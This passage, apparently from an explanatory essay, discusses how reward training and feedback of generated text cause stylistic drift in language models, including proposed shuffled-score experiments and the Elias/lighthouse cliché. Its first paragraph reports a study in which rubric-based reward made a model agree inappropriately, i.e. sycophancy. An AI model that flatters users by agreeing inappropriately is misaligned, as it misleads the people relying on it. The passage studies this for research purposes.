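The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change only the reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with pairs of grading rubrics, one emphasising a value such as empathy and the other suppressing it. After 1,000 training steps, models trained on the emphasised rubrics agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. The researchers had selected values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. The experiment therefore shows that a rubric can cause sycophancy, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary rubrics do so.

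A fuller experiment would also vary whether generated text returns to training. Starting from one saved model, researchers could run four conditions, with ten random seeds in each:

| | Real scores | Shuffled scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on human text | Reward alone | Neither |
| Fine-tuning on generated text | Both | Returned text alone |

Every condition would alternate fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and generate text at temperature 1. Shuffling the scores among the responses to each prompt keeps the amount of training similar but breaks the link between a trait and its reward.

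If em dash use rose in nearly every run with real reward scores but changed in no consistent direction with shuffled ones, the reward would be responsible. If it rose consistently whenever generated text was fed back into training, even with shuffled scores, the cause would more likely be a fitting bias. Larger samples would then show whether any remaining differences between runs came from chance.

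The word-swap test that OpenAI could have run on "goblin" would also work here, with commas replacing the em dashes. It takes much less compute than retraining, but it can miss a reward for a broader style that happens to include em dashes. The full experiment would detect such a reward.

Searching the training data is sometimes enough to tell the two kinds of drift apart. Chatbot stories often feature a character called Elias and a lighthouse. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced this cliché in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Such a search requires data that the developers of most commercial chatbots don't publish. It also can't show why those stories were there, and an earlier model's rewarded habits may have shaped them.
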